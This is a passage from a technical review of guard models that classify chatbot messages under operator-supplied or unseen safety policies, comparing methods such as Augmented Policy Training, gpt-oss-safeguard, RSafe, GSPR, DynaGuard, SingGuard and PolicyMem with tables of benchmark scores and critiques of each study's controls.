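The request for perverse words has the label "safe" in Aegis. The team gave the prompt and the policy to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general model from Anthropic, and asked which category came closest to covering it. Claude chose Harassment and rewrote that guideline to forbid lists of insults or slurs. The training data then contained the prompt twice, once with the original guideline and the target "safe", and once with the new guideline and the target "unsafe, S10", so a model that ignores the guideline must get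 one of them wrong.

If no existing category came close, Claude wrote a new one. If the prompt was thoroughly ordinary, it left the policy alone, and the prompt went through category deletion instead. Each of the 24,096 original examples got one altered copy:

| Change | Copies | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Categories deleted, unsafe prompt | 12,206 | unsafe |
| Categories deleted, safe prompt | 4,138 | safe |
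| New category added | 4,788 | unsafe |
| Existing guideline edited | 2,964 | unsafe |

About 30% of the new categories concerned manipulation. The rest ranged from deception and impersonation to academic dishonesty and labour exploitation.

Deletion always leaves at least one violated category in the list, so an unsafe prompt stays unsafe. Meta did the opposite for the first Llama Guard, dropping the violated category and changing the label to "safe". Guideline editing doesn't turn unsafe prompts into safe ones either. Liu and colleagues explain that an unsafe prompt may break several rules, so a language model would have to rewrite all of them correctly to make the prompt safe.

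On the financial set, the F1 scores were:

| | Safe/unsafe decision | Category naming |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, untuned | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Llama 1B, ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Llama 1B, Augmented Policy Training | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 2B, untuned | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2B, ordinary training | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 2B, Augmented Policy Training | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, untuned | 0.81 | 0.50 |

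Llama 1B improves greatly, making the safe/unsafe decision about as well as a general model eight times its size. Its small size matters because a filter has to check every message. On Aegis 2.0, its F1 stayed at 0.87 for the safe/unsafe decision and fell only slightly for category naming, from 0.80 to 0.78.

For Gemma 2B, the method only repairs the damage from ordinary training, since the untuned model gets the same F1 on the financial set. The method improves category naming on that set, but on Do-Not-Answer it lowers category naming from the untuned model's 0.45 to 0.35, and recall from 0.74 to 0.57.

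The Llama model's improvement was also uneven across the financial categories. It missed 45% of trading-advice requests, down from 92% and close to the 39% that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct missed. Its F1 for naming the category was 0.82 for personal information, but 0.35 for Financial Services Impartiality and 0.07 for defamation.

### Better reading or just more flags?

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on Llama 1B. All the results are for the safe/unsafe decision on the financial set:

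| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Aegis 2.0, every example twice | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| With shuffled categories | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| With category deletion | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| With guideline editing | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| With deletion and editing | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| With deletion, editing and shuffling | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

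Duplicating the data didn't help, so the gain doesn't come from having more examples. Deletion alone produced half the gain. Guideline editing alone made the model flag far too many queries. According to the paper, it flagged every query, but if 38% of the queries are unsafe, a precision of 0.50 would mean it flagged about three quarters of all queries.

A likely reason is that, with editing alone, every edited policy in the training data is labeled "unsafe". The model can learn to answer "unsafe" whenever a policy is unfamiliar, regardless of what was changed. Deletion weakens this shortcut by adding altered policies with safe prompts, but doesn't remove it, since 83% of the altered copies in the full method are unsafe, compared with 51% of the originals.

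The method also changes the balance of labels. Claude found a rule against 7,752 of the 11,890 safe prompts, so the share of unsafe examples in the training data rose from 51% to 67%. A model trained on a larger share of unsafe examples should flag more, as the Qwen team found with their strict and loose models. This could explain some of the rise in recall from 0.55 to 0.78. Duplicating every example keeps the balance the same, so that control doesn't test for this effect. A better control would have been to duplicate only unsafe examples, or to lower the ordinary model's threshold until its precision was also 0.90.

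Category naming is the better evidence that the method taught the model to use the policy. The precision of the Llama model's category names on the financial set rose from 0.02 to 0.47, and flagging more often wouldn't produce that rise. Much of it may come from the renumbering that accompanies deletion. The paper doesn't report category naming for each part of the method, so it's hard to say how much the edited guidelines added.

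### Medical ethics and regulations

Liu and colleagues report two more tests as evidence that the method works outside finance:

| | MedSafetyBench, recall | MedSafetyBench, category naming | AIR-Bench, recall | AIR-Bench, category naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Llama 1B, untuned | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
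| Llama 1B, ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Llama 1B, Augmented Policy Training | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.23 |

This evidence is weak. Both sets contain only unsafe prompts, so a filter that flags everything would have perfect recall, and the untuned Llama model flags nearly all of them. Its recall of 0.99 on medical prompts could reflect an ability to recognise breaches of medical ethics or a tendency to flag any medical question. Its performance at naming the harm category favours the second explanation, since its F1 is 0.14 and a random guess among the nine categories would be right about 11% of the time.

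Llama Guard 3 8B is much better than the new model at naming categories on both sets. The team didn't run any of the 8B base models on either set, so these results don't extend the comparison of guard and base models to medicine or regulation.

That leaves the financial set as the only unseen policy with safe prompts, and it wasn't completely unseen for Augmented Policy Training. The team used 800 other queries from the same dataset as validation data during development. Their instructions to Claude for inventing new rules also listed financial services as an area to consider. Neither revealed the test answers, but both could have given the new models an advantage over Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. The data and the labelling standard also come from the team's own organisation, and an outside test on another company's rules would be more convincing.

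Liu and colleagues trained only on policy changes that either keep a prompt's label or change it from safe to unsafe. The charity that permits advice on safer drug doses needs some labels changed from unsafe to safe, and a model trained on new prohibitions might do worse there than an ordinary guard model. None of the six datasets was built to test such a policy.

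## Guard models that reason over a supplied policy

Several guard models from 2025 and 2026 take the operator's policy and generate an explanation of how it applies to the message before giving a verdict. With Llama Guard 2, a Meta developer wrote this reasoning by hand and added it to the prompt after the model did not apply a bank's rule about competitors.

Stating which rule applies before choosing a label might help a model connect "Goldman Sachs" with "competitor", or it might only add a plausible explanation to the label the model would have chosen anyway. Most of these models were also trained on many more policies than Llama Guard was, so outperforming older guard models doesn't prove that the reasoning helped.

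### A policy in, an explained verdict out

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, 20b and 120b, each fine-tuned from the gpt-oss model of the same size. The developer supplies a policy and a text, and the model returns its reasoning and a conclusion. If the reasoning shows that the model misread a rule, the developer can reword the rule and try again without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives examples of domain rules, such as a gaming forum's rule for finding posts about cheating and a review site's rule for screening out fake reviews.

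The model is an open version of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner on labelling tasks and rewarded it when its judgement matched that of human experts.

In the main published test, the model judges each text under several policies at once. OpenAI counts the answer as correct only if every verdict is right:

| Model | All verdicts right |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
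| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, untuned | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, untuned | 32.1% |

These figures understate how accurate the models are on each policy. If each text came with five policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right about 86% of the time on each policy would get all five right 46% of the time, and one that was right 80% of the time would get all five right 33% of the time. With ten policies, per-policy accuracies of 93% and 89% would give the same scores. So the 14-point gap between the two 120b models could reflect a difference of only 3 to 6 points per policy.

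The comparison with untuned models of the same size is a good control, and fine-tuning clearly helped on this test. But OpenAI doesn't publish the policies, or say how many there were or whether the model was trained on them. We therefore can't tell which of the four kinds of unseen category the result covers, or whether it involves an unseen policy at all.

The two public datasets in the report contain mostly familiar harms, so they don't show how well the models handle unfamiliar ones. OpenAI used its current internal policies for the OpenAI Moderation dataset and a short prompt adapted from them for ToxicChat. Fine-tuning raised F1 by 2.5 to 4.2 points.

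An outside comparison in *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) found no such gain on eight datasets, again mostly of familiar harms. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b averaged an F1 of 0.78, while the untuned gpt-oss-20b, given a generic prompt for judging safety, averaged 0.81. The prompts differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fine-tuning, but it suggests that the advantage in OpenAI's own tests may not carry over to other people's labels.

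### When OpenAI would train a classifier instead

OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard when harms are new or changing, when the subject is too nuanced for small classifiers to handle well, when developers have too few examples to train a classifier, and when good labels matter more than speed.

However, it reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for "more complex risks". This doesn't make clear which approach a developer should choose for a risk that is both nuanced and complex. The number of available labels is probably a better basis for the choice. A large social network can collect tens of thousands of labelled posts about self-harm, but a furniture shop that has just banned talk of competitors has no labelled examples.

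In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, and its reasoning model, Safety Reasoner, reviews only that content. This saves a lot of computation, but any unsafe text the classifiers miss never reaches Safety Reasoner. If the classifiers pick out 95% of the unsafe texts, the full system can catch at most 95%.

New rules also have no fast classifier for the first stage yet. The furniture shop could search for competitors' names instead. A site that wants to find fake reviews has no equally simple filter, so it might have to run the large model on every review.

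### Rewarding the right verdict

In *RSafe*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025) used about 10,000 public examples to train a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to reason. They used a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores each one, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

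The reward for an answer is

$$\rho = \alpha f + (1-\alpha)\,a$$

where $f$ is 1 if the answer has the required format (reasoning first, then the verdict), and $a$ is 1 if the format is right and the verdict also matches the label. One of their examples is a user who wants to live secretly in an abandoned ski lodge to avoid paying rent, which the dataset labels unsafe. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, four answers might score like this:

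| Answer | $f$ | $a$ | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, then "unsafe" | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | +0.475 |
| Reasoning, then "unsafe" | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | +0.475 |
| Reasoning, then "safe" | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.425 |
| "Unsafe" with no reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | −0.525 |

The program never checks what the reasoning contains, and the training prompts always list the same 18 categories, by name only. A model can therefore earn the full reward by recognising harm in general and writing something suitable before the verdict.

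Zheng and colleagues kept WildGuard's data out of training and tested RSafe on WildGuardTest, once with its own 18 categories in the prompt and once with WildGuard's. The F1 scores were:

| | All prompts | Plain prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSafe, own categories | 0.772 | 0.845 | 0.668 |
| RSafe, WildGuard's categories | 0.823 | 0.899 | 0.717 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.772 | 0.872 | 0.609 |

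Giving RSafe the target taxonomy raised its F1 by 0.051, which accounts for all of its lead over Llama Guard 3. Accuracy rose by only 0.017, so some of the F1 gain may come from flagging more text.

Most of the categories were ones from RSafe's training list under different names. Zheng and colleagues present two prompts as violations that the training list doesn't cover. One is a request for Superman's home address, which WildGuard classes as private information, and the other is a request for invented quotations denying climate change, which it classes as misinformation. But the training list includes "Privacy & PII" and "Misinformation & Manipulation". When given WildGuard's list, RSafe flagged the request for Superman's address, even though its reasoning described the request as appearing benign. The flag matches the label, but an operator might not want this request flagged.

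The WildGuardTest comparison does not include an untuned model, but Zheng and colleagues ran the untuned Qwen model, with the same instruction to reason, on six other datasets. Reinforcement learning raised F1 by 0.030 to 0.115 on the four that supplied training examples. On the two that supplied none, F1 rose from 0.758 to 0.764 for OpenAI Moderation and from 0.374 to 0.816 for replies to XSTest prompts. The training data included a separate collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, much like those in XSTest, so the XSTest gain probably reflects fewer false alarms rather than better handling of new categories.

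### Training on many policies

*GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) changed both the reward and the policies. Its training data comes from several datasets, with 19 taxonomies and 167 categories in total. Each prompt lists a random selection of categories from the dataset's own taxonomy, always including the one that the text violates. An unsafe text therefore keeps its unsafe label, whereas the first Llama Guard's training could leave out the violated category and relabel the text as safe.

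The model first learns the format from 1,383 explanations that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote after seeing the correct answers. GRPO then uses this reward:

$$R = R_f\,(0.55\,R_s + 0.45\,R_c)$$

$R_s$ is 1 for the right safe/unsafe decision, and $R_c$ is 1 for the right category. $R_f$ is 1 for the right format, 0 for a wrong one, and 0.5 if the model adds unneeded text after its reasoning. For the request about the ski lodge, "unsafe" with the criminal planning category scores 1, "unsafe" with the wrong category scores 0.55, and "safe" with no category scores 0. Unlike in RSafe, the model must pick the right category from the list to get the full reward.

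Li and colleagues held out four datasets: OpenAI Moderation, Do-Not-Answer, HEx-PHI and T2T. The last two are a set of harmful instructions and a synthetic set of questions with answers. The prompt contained the target taxonomy in every run, so there is no comparison with and without it. They also retrained RSafe on their own data, with its usual fixed list. The accuracies, averaged over the four sets, were:

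| | Safe/unsafe decision | Category naming |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untuned | 86.9% | 54.5% |
| – with RSafe's method | 91.6% | 25.2% |
| – with RSafe's reward, varied lists | 92.8% | 74.1% |
| – with GSPR's full method | 92.8% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 92.7% | 76.5% |
| – with RSafe's method | 91.8% | 18.5% |
| – with RSafe's reward, varied lists | 93.0% | 72.2% |
| – with GSPR's full method | 93.1% | 79.9% |
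| ShieldGemma 9B | 91.3% | 77.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0% | 71.2% |

The most useful comparison is between the two versions trained with RSafe's reward, since both reason before answering and neither is rewarded for naming the category. The Qwen3 version named the right category 18.5% of the time when trained with a fixed list, far less often than before training, and 72.2% of the time when trained with varied lists. Learning to reason evidently doesn't stop a model from becoming tied to a single taxonomy. Part of the gap may come from the output format, because RSafe's training prompt doesn't ask for a category and GSPR's does.

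In the table, the full GSPR method improves Qwen2.5 a great deal but helps Qwen3-8B much less, because that model was already good at this task without any safety fine-tuning. GSPR raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by only 0.4 points for the safe/unsafe decision and 3.4 points for category naming. Most of the category-naming gain comes from HEx-PHI, where accuracy rose from 42% to 53%. On OpenAI Moderation, the fine-tuned model did slightly worse than the untuned one on both tasks. ShieldGemma 9B, which doesn't reason before its verdict, named categories about as well as the untuned Qwen3-8B.

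These sets are also easy to score well on. HEx-PHI has no safe prompts, so a filter that flags everything gets a perfect safe/unsafe score. In Do-Not-Answer, 854 of the 939 replies are safe, so a filter that labelled every reply "safe" would get 90.9% on both measures, compared with 92.3% and 90.3% for GSPR with Qwen3.

Nearly all the held-out categories are renamed versions of hate, violence, self-harm and other harms in the training data. Li and colleagues trained on workplace and education rules from Kang and colleagues' collection. They could have run a harder test using the collection's finance and law rules, which are further from ordinary safety policies.

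### Custom rules for businesses

DynaGuard is a better test of domain rules. Hoover and colleagues wrote about 500 rules by hand, expanded them to 5,000 with language models, and combined them into 40,000 training policies. Some rules are unrelated to harm, such as "Use no more than three sentences in a response". They also handcrafted a test set of 543 conversations that shares no rules with the training set.

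The test policies are long, with a median of 10 rules and a maximum of 91. The guard model must determine whether the chatbot broke any of them at any point in the conversation. GPT-4o labelled the training conversations one rule at a time, because general models do best that way, but DynaGuard checks the conversation against the whole policy at once.

Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of only 0.131 on this test, but the set-up didn't suit the model. The team put the whole policy into one custom category called "Policy Violations", whereas Meta trained Llama Guard 3 on lists of short categories. Many of the conversations are also hard for other reasons, such as users trying to talk the chatbot into breaking its rules. Llama Guard 3 can't enforce policies like these as it stands, but the score doesn't measure how much of the failure comes from the unfamiliar rules.

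DynaGuard can reason first or answer directly, depending on a tag at the start of its output. Both modes use the same weights, so comparing them isolates the effect of writing out the reasoning at run time. Answering directly lowered F1 by only 1.3 points, but the evaluation also covered ordinary safety datasets, where reasoning may matter less. The direct mode may also have benefited from reasoning in training, since a third of the fine-tuning examples and all of the later reinforcement learning included it. Even so, much of DynaGuard's ability to apply unfamiliar rules seems to come from training on thousands of policies.

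Untuned Qwen models, given the same instructions and also asked to reason, were the right control for DynaGuard. Untuned Qwen3's accuracy fell as policies grew from one rule to more than 40. The 8B DynaGuard also beat GPT-4o-mini on the custom rules.

A model that applies new rules well may still enforce a rule that has been removed. In the *LPG* test, which deletes the violated rules, DynaGuard-8B usually kept its "unsafe" label. This is probably because Hoover and colleagues generated each conversation for a particular policy, so the model was rarely trained on the same conversation with opposite labels under two policies.

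### Looking up the policy and debating it

CourtGuard involves no fine-tuning. Suleymanov and colleagues split the policy documents into short passages and retrieve the ones most similar to the chatbot's reply. One copy of a general model then argues that the reply is dangerous, and a second defends it. After two rounds, a third copy acts as judge and scores the reply from 1 to 3 for breaking the rules and from 1 to 3 for the risk of real-world harm. A total of up to 3 means "safe", 4 means "borderline" and 5 or 6 means "unsafe".

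This scale doesn't work for domain rules that are harmless to break. If the furniture shop's chatbot recommends a competitor's sofa, the reply might score 3 for breaking the rules but only 1 for real-world harm. With a total of 4, even a blatant violation would be "borderline" unless the operator changed the scale.

The most informative test replaced the safety policy with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism. On 100 edits, half of them vandalism, CourtGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b were each right 90% of the time, and the untuned gpt-oss-20b was right 86% of the time. A difference of four edits in 100 could easily be chance. The untuned model's high score also suggests that the task doesn't depend much on the supplied text, perhaps because Wikipedia's rules appear widely online and the model learned them in pretraining.

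Suleymanov and colleagues also tested CourtGuard on 33 privacy and copyright cases, using European legislation as the policy. A legal expert agreed with 31 of the 33 results (93.9%). The expert was reviewing CourtGuard's verdicts and arguments, which makes agreement more likely than if the expert had judged the cases first. The test did not compare CourtGuard with an untuned model.

### Switching rules on and off

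SingGuard, a June 2026 model for text and images, deals most directly with the problem of models that ignore the policy. Its training data includes the same content under different policies, with the label recalculated for each. To vary the policies, its developers removed rules, rewrote them, added exceptions and invented new rules. Some of these changes switch a text's label from unsafe to safe, which Augmented Policy Training never does.

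The reinforcement learning that followed gave a reward of 0.8 for the right safe/unsafe decision and 0.2 for the right rule. SingGuard writes a quick "safe" or "unsafe" before it reasons, and the team found that its reasoning sometimes just justified this first answer. They therefore excluded the first word from the update so that training could reward reasoning that corrected it.

To test the model, *SingGuard* uses 2,000 examples, 500 for each kind of policy change. "Fast" means a direct answer and "slow" means reasoning about each rule. The accuracies were:

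| Policy change | Correct verdict | Qwen3-VL-8B, untuned | Qwen3-8B, untuned, reasoning | SingGuard, fast | SingGuard, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rule replaces the old one and still forbids the text | Unsafe | 0.524 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.758 |
| Harmless text, only irrelevant rules added | Safe | 0.944 | 0.918 | 0.892 | 0.916 |
| Rule against the text removed | Safe | 0.738 | 0.704 | 0.680 | 0.722 |
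| New rule forbids a harmless text | Unsafe | 0.380 | 0.492 | 0.542 | 0.570 |
| Average | | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

A model that ignored the policy and always gave the usual label would get the first two rows right and the other two wrong, for an average of 0.50. All the models, including the untuned ones, score higher than that.

SingGuard's gains are in the two rows where the correct verdict is "unsafe". In the first row, a new rule covers a familiar harm, which is close to renaming a category. The last row contains domain rules and perhaps some new harms. SingGuard caught 57% of the violations there, compared with 38% for the untuned Qwen3-VL-8B. Its gain over a general model of the same size that also reasons is 8 points in that row and 6 points on average.

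When a rule was removed, SingGuard was slightly less accurate than the untuned Qwen3-VL-8B, at 0.722 against 0.738. With 500 examples, that difference could be noise, but there is no sign that training SingGuard on exactly this kind of change helped.

The test removes the matching rule instead of adding an exception to it, so it also doesn't cover a policy like the drug charity's. SingGuard's training included such exceptions, but the four rows don't measure how well it follows them.

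### Reading the explanation

Besides any gain in accuracy, these models give the operator written reasoning that might explain a mistake, whereas the JP Morgan user received only the word "safe".

These explanations are useful but not fully reliable. Li and colleagues had two students check GSPR's reasoning on OpenAI's dataset. Both students accepted the reasoning behind 74 of 80 correct verdicts. Of 80 wrong verdicts, 20 came from misreading the policy and 17 from flagging content that the policy allows. In another 10, the verdict contradicted the reasoning.

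In one case, the retrained RSafe judged advice on making a timid dog aggressive. It went through 18 categories but left out animal abuse, the correct one. It then noted that such training might break animal welfare laws, but still answered "safe". OpenAI warns of a similar problem with gpt-oss-safeguard, whose reasoning can include statements that don't reflect the policy it was given. An operator who rewords a guideline based on one of the model's explanations should therefore test the new wording on other messages too.

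### The cost in time and computation

Reasoning makes a guard model slower, roughly in proportion to how much it writes. Li and colleagues counted the average number of words per verdict:

| Model | Words |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1.3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3 |
| GSPR, from Qwen2.5-7B | 34 |
| GSPR, from Qwen3-8B | 78 |
| RSafe, from Qwen2.5-7B | 188 |
| RSafe, from Qwen3-8B | 362 |
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 371 |

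GSPR is only slightly more accurate on unseen taxonomies than its base model, the untuned Qwen3-8B, but it writes about a fifth as much. The Qwen2.5 version of GSPR became more accurate as its reasoning got shorter. After the first stage of training, it wrote 291 words per verdict and named 73% of the held-out categories correctly. After reinforcement learning, it wrote 34 words and named 80% correctly. Thirty-four words are too few to discuss a dozen categories one by one, so the final model presumably goes straight to the most likely one.

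CourtGuard is among the guards that need the most computation. With two rounds of debate, it makes at least five calls to a large model per message, in addition to retrieval. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computation in some of its recent launches.

SingGuard has the clearest published figures on what the reasoning adds and what it costs. It also has a hybrid mode, which stops after the first word if the model is confident enough and reasons only if it isn't:

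| Mode | Accuracy under changed policies | Seconds per text | Hours for 10,000 texts, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.720 | 0.43 | 1.2 |
| Hybrid | 0.738 | 0.67 | 1.9 |
| Slow | 0.742 | 7.28 | 20.2 |

Full reasoning takes 17 times as long as a direct answer and adds 2.2 percentage points. Hybrid mode gets most of that gain and takes about 1.5 times as long as fast mode. Its average time implies that it uses reasoning on fewer than one text in ten.

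Hybrid mode depends on the model's confidence, though, and a guard model can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar rule, as Llama Guard 2 was about the Goldman Sachs message. A hybrid model that was equally confident would skip the reasoning that might have corrected the error.

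## Tests that hold out whole policies

Inan and colleagues never trained Llama Guard without a category and then tested it on that category. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 come closer by testing models on whole taxonomies or policies missing from training. The meaning of a good score in these tests depends on whether the model is given the new policy and whether a general notion of harm is enough to answer correctly.

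### Leaving out one taxonomy at a time

PolicyMem, a system for judging chatbot replies, turns each category's description into eight directions in a 256-dimensional space. It turns each question and reply into a vector $z$ of length 1 in the same space. The match between the text and category $p$ is

$$e_p = \lVert U_p^{\top} z \rVert^2$$

where the columns of $U_p$ are the category's directions. The match is 1 if $z$ lies entirely within those directions and 0 if it is at right angles to all of them. The text's overall score is its highest match, so a reply that matches violence at 0.7, privacy at 0.2 and drugs at 0.1 scores 0.7.

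*PolicyMem* uses five datasets (BeaverTails, WildGuardMix, Aegis 2.0, BingoGuard and SafeRLHF), each with its own taxonomy of 11 to 20 categories. The researchers trained the system on four datasets and tested it on the fifth, holding out each dataset in turn. They measured AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe text scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. A random ranking has an AUROC of 0.5.

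The average AUROC was 0.958 when the system had trained on all five datasets and 0.930 when it had not trained on the dataset it was tested on. So out of 100 random pairs of an unsafe and a safe reply, it ranked about 93 correctly instead of 96. The small drop is impressive, especially because leaving out a taxonomy also leaves out the kind of text in its dataset.

PolicyMem's score can't have come from applying the new policy, because the system never had that policy. The researchers removed the held-out taxonomy's categories and did not restore their descriptions for the test, so the score was the best match with a category from one of the other four taxonomies. A threatening reply from BeaverTails, for example, can score highly by matching another dataset's violence category. The five taxonomies overlap a lot, so most of the held-out categories were still in the system under other names.

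The paper includes a theorem about when this works. Let $e_Q$ be the match that a text would have with a new category, and let $\delta$ be the distance between that category's directions and those of the closest existing category, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

$$\max_p e_p \ge e_Q - \delta$$

A text that would match the new category at 0.8 scores at least 0.7 without that category if the closest existing one is 0.1 away. If the closest one is 0.9 away, the lower bound is −0.1, which guarantees nothing. A furniture shop's rule against discussing competitors is probably far from every category in the five taxonomies, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the system to enforce it.

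Like AUPRC, AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. The researchers note that their scores separate safe from unsafe replies within each dataset, but one threshold may not work for all five.

### Adding the written policy back

In another experiment, the researchers trained PolicyMem without Aegis 2.0, then added descriptions of the dataset's 20 categories but no labelled examples. Its safe/unsafe decisions reached 92% of the performance of a system trained on all the datasets together. It was much worse at naming the violated categories. Its mean average precision was only 0.271, where 1 means the violated categories always rank first. A random order would score about 0.21 if the system ranked only the 20 Aegis categories.

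The way PolicyMem reaches a verdict helps explain the difference. The part that decides between "safe" and "unsafe" receives seven numbers that summarise the matches, such as the highest, the average and the gap between the top two. It doesn't receive the text or the category names. An unsafe reply therefore only has to match any one category strongly to be flagged.

*PolicyMem* says the added descriptions provide a strong signal for detection. They may have helped, but the leave-one-out test had already shown good detection without them. Comparing the same score with and without the descriptions would have shown how much they added. Category naming recovered to 93% of the jointly trained level with 50 labelled examples per category, or up to 1,000 examples for Aegis 2.0.

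The order of the categories can also affect the result. When a text-based version of the same base model was given all the policies in one prompt, shuffling the list changed the category it ranked first in 28.3% of unsafe cases, compared with 5.5% when it scored each policy separately. An operator who adds a rule to a long list could therefore change how the model applies the existing ones.

### How far a general sense of harm goes

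The five taxonomies in the PolicyMem test mostly cover ordinary harms. Kang and colleagues instead tested 19 guard models and moderation services on domain-specific rules, using Poly-Guard, the dataset on which ShieldGemma did badly. Poly-Guard (unrelated to the multilingual guard model PolyGuard) has more than 1,000 rules in over 400 categories. Language models wrote texts that break these rules, then rewrote each text to comply while keeping its topic.

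A selection of the F1 scores:

| | Cybersecurity | Finance | Law | Code generation | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.816 | 0.496 | 0.442 | 0.138 | 0.327 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.835 | 0.585 | 0.566 | 0.390 | 0.060 |
| WildGuard | 0.802 | 0.865 | 0.764 | 0.550 | 0.664 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 0.850 | 0.904 | 0.802 | 0.638 | 0.782 |
| OpenAI's newer moderation API | 0.591 | 0.166 | 0.089 | 0.003 | 0.169 |
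| Flagging everything | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

None of the 19 classifiers did as well on code generation as a filter that flags everything, and the best of them scored 0.640. On finance, six did better than that filter.

The scores also vary within a domain. On rules from Instagram, the average F1 over all 19 classifiers was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Kang and colleagues report that the standard deviation across categories was generally above 0.10. Most errors were missed violations. On social media rules, average precision was 0.701 and average recall was 0.479.

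Newer versions of Llama Guard covered more of Instagram's 23 categories. The average F1 rose from 0.294 for the first version to 0.605 for the fourth, and the score for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. This fits Meta's approach of adding categories and training data. But the score for hate speech fell slightly between versions 3 and 4, from 0.777 to 0.734. On GDPR, the second version scored 0.644, ten times the fourth version's score.

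Like ShieldGemma's results on this dataset, these scores probably depend more on how much of each policy a guard model's default categories already cover than on how well the model applies a new policy. OpenAI's API could not have used the domain rules.

The high scores on finance also need careful interpretation. Kang and colleagues' finance domain focuses on fraud, disinformation, insider trading and money laundering, most of which a model can recognise as crimes. Granite Guardian scored 0.904 on it, although a larger Granite Guardian model had missed most requests for trading advice under Bloomberg's policy. A model with only a general sense of harm can still tell the harmful texts from their rewritten safe versions, because the rewriting keeps the subject but removes the bad intent.

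### Training on one image policy and testing on others

Two teams tested models on the same images under several policies. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) started with 62 unsafe images and used an image editor to make a safe version of each, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled the images under five policies, ranging from Policy 1, which allows every image, to Policy 5, which prohibits even a kiss and which 59% of the images violate.

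The team fine-tuned a general image model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on one policy at a time and tested it on all five. The scores are accuracy for policy 1 and F1 for the others, out of 100:

| Training | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Fine-tuned on policy 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on policy 4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
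| Fine-tuned on policy 5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on policy 5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

The dramatic result in the second row isn't very informative, because all the training labels under policy 1 are "safe". Any classifier trained on them would learn to answer "safe" every time, as this model did.

The third row is better evidence. Training on policy 4 made the model better at policy 4 but lowered its score on the stricter policy 5 by 12 points. The model also let through more images under policy 1. It seems to have applied the strictness of its training policy to the others. After training on policy 5, the model let through fewer images under policy 1, but its scores on policies 3 and 4 improved slightly. Its scores on policies 1 and 2 fell by only 6.8 and 1.4 points on a small test set, though Piao and colleagues describe these losses as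 severe.

Policy 1 is a useful test of models not trained on these policies. Under it, "all speech is permitted" except speech that breaks other policies, such as incitement to violence. The untuned Qwen model still flagged 53% of the images, ShieldGemma 2 flagged 55%, and QwenGuard-7B, a specialised image guard model, flagged 84%. A few of those flags may be defensible under the exception. The Llama Guard model in the comparison flagged nothing under policy 1, but it also caught none of the unsafe images under policies 2, 3 and 5.

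Fine-tuning may have damaged QwenGuard's more basic ability to follow instructions. On four general tests of image understanding, it averaged 36.0, compared with 56.9 for the untuned Qwen model. When asked a multiple-choice question about the number of cars in a photo, it wrote a safety assessment. A model that can't follow a simple instruction about how to answer is unlikely to follow a new policy reliably.

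Piao and colleagues' remedy is to train with reinforcement learning. A model trained this way on the same data as QwenGuard kept its general ability, scoring 57.0, but averaged only 45.6 on the five new policies, below the untuned model's 48.7. Adding edited image pairs to the training data raised that average to 49.4, but with so few images, the gain over the untuned model is too small to mean much.

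### The policy-flip score

PolicyShiftBench, from Song and colleagues, has more policies and a score designed for this question. It covers seven risk categories, such as nudity, violence and privacy, and has 28 policies written for different settings. Each prompt contains one policy from every category, and the correct answer is "block" if the image violates any of them.

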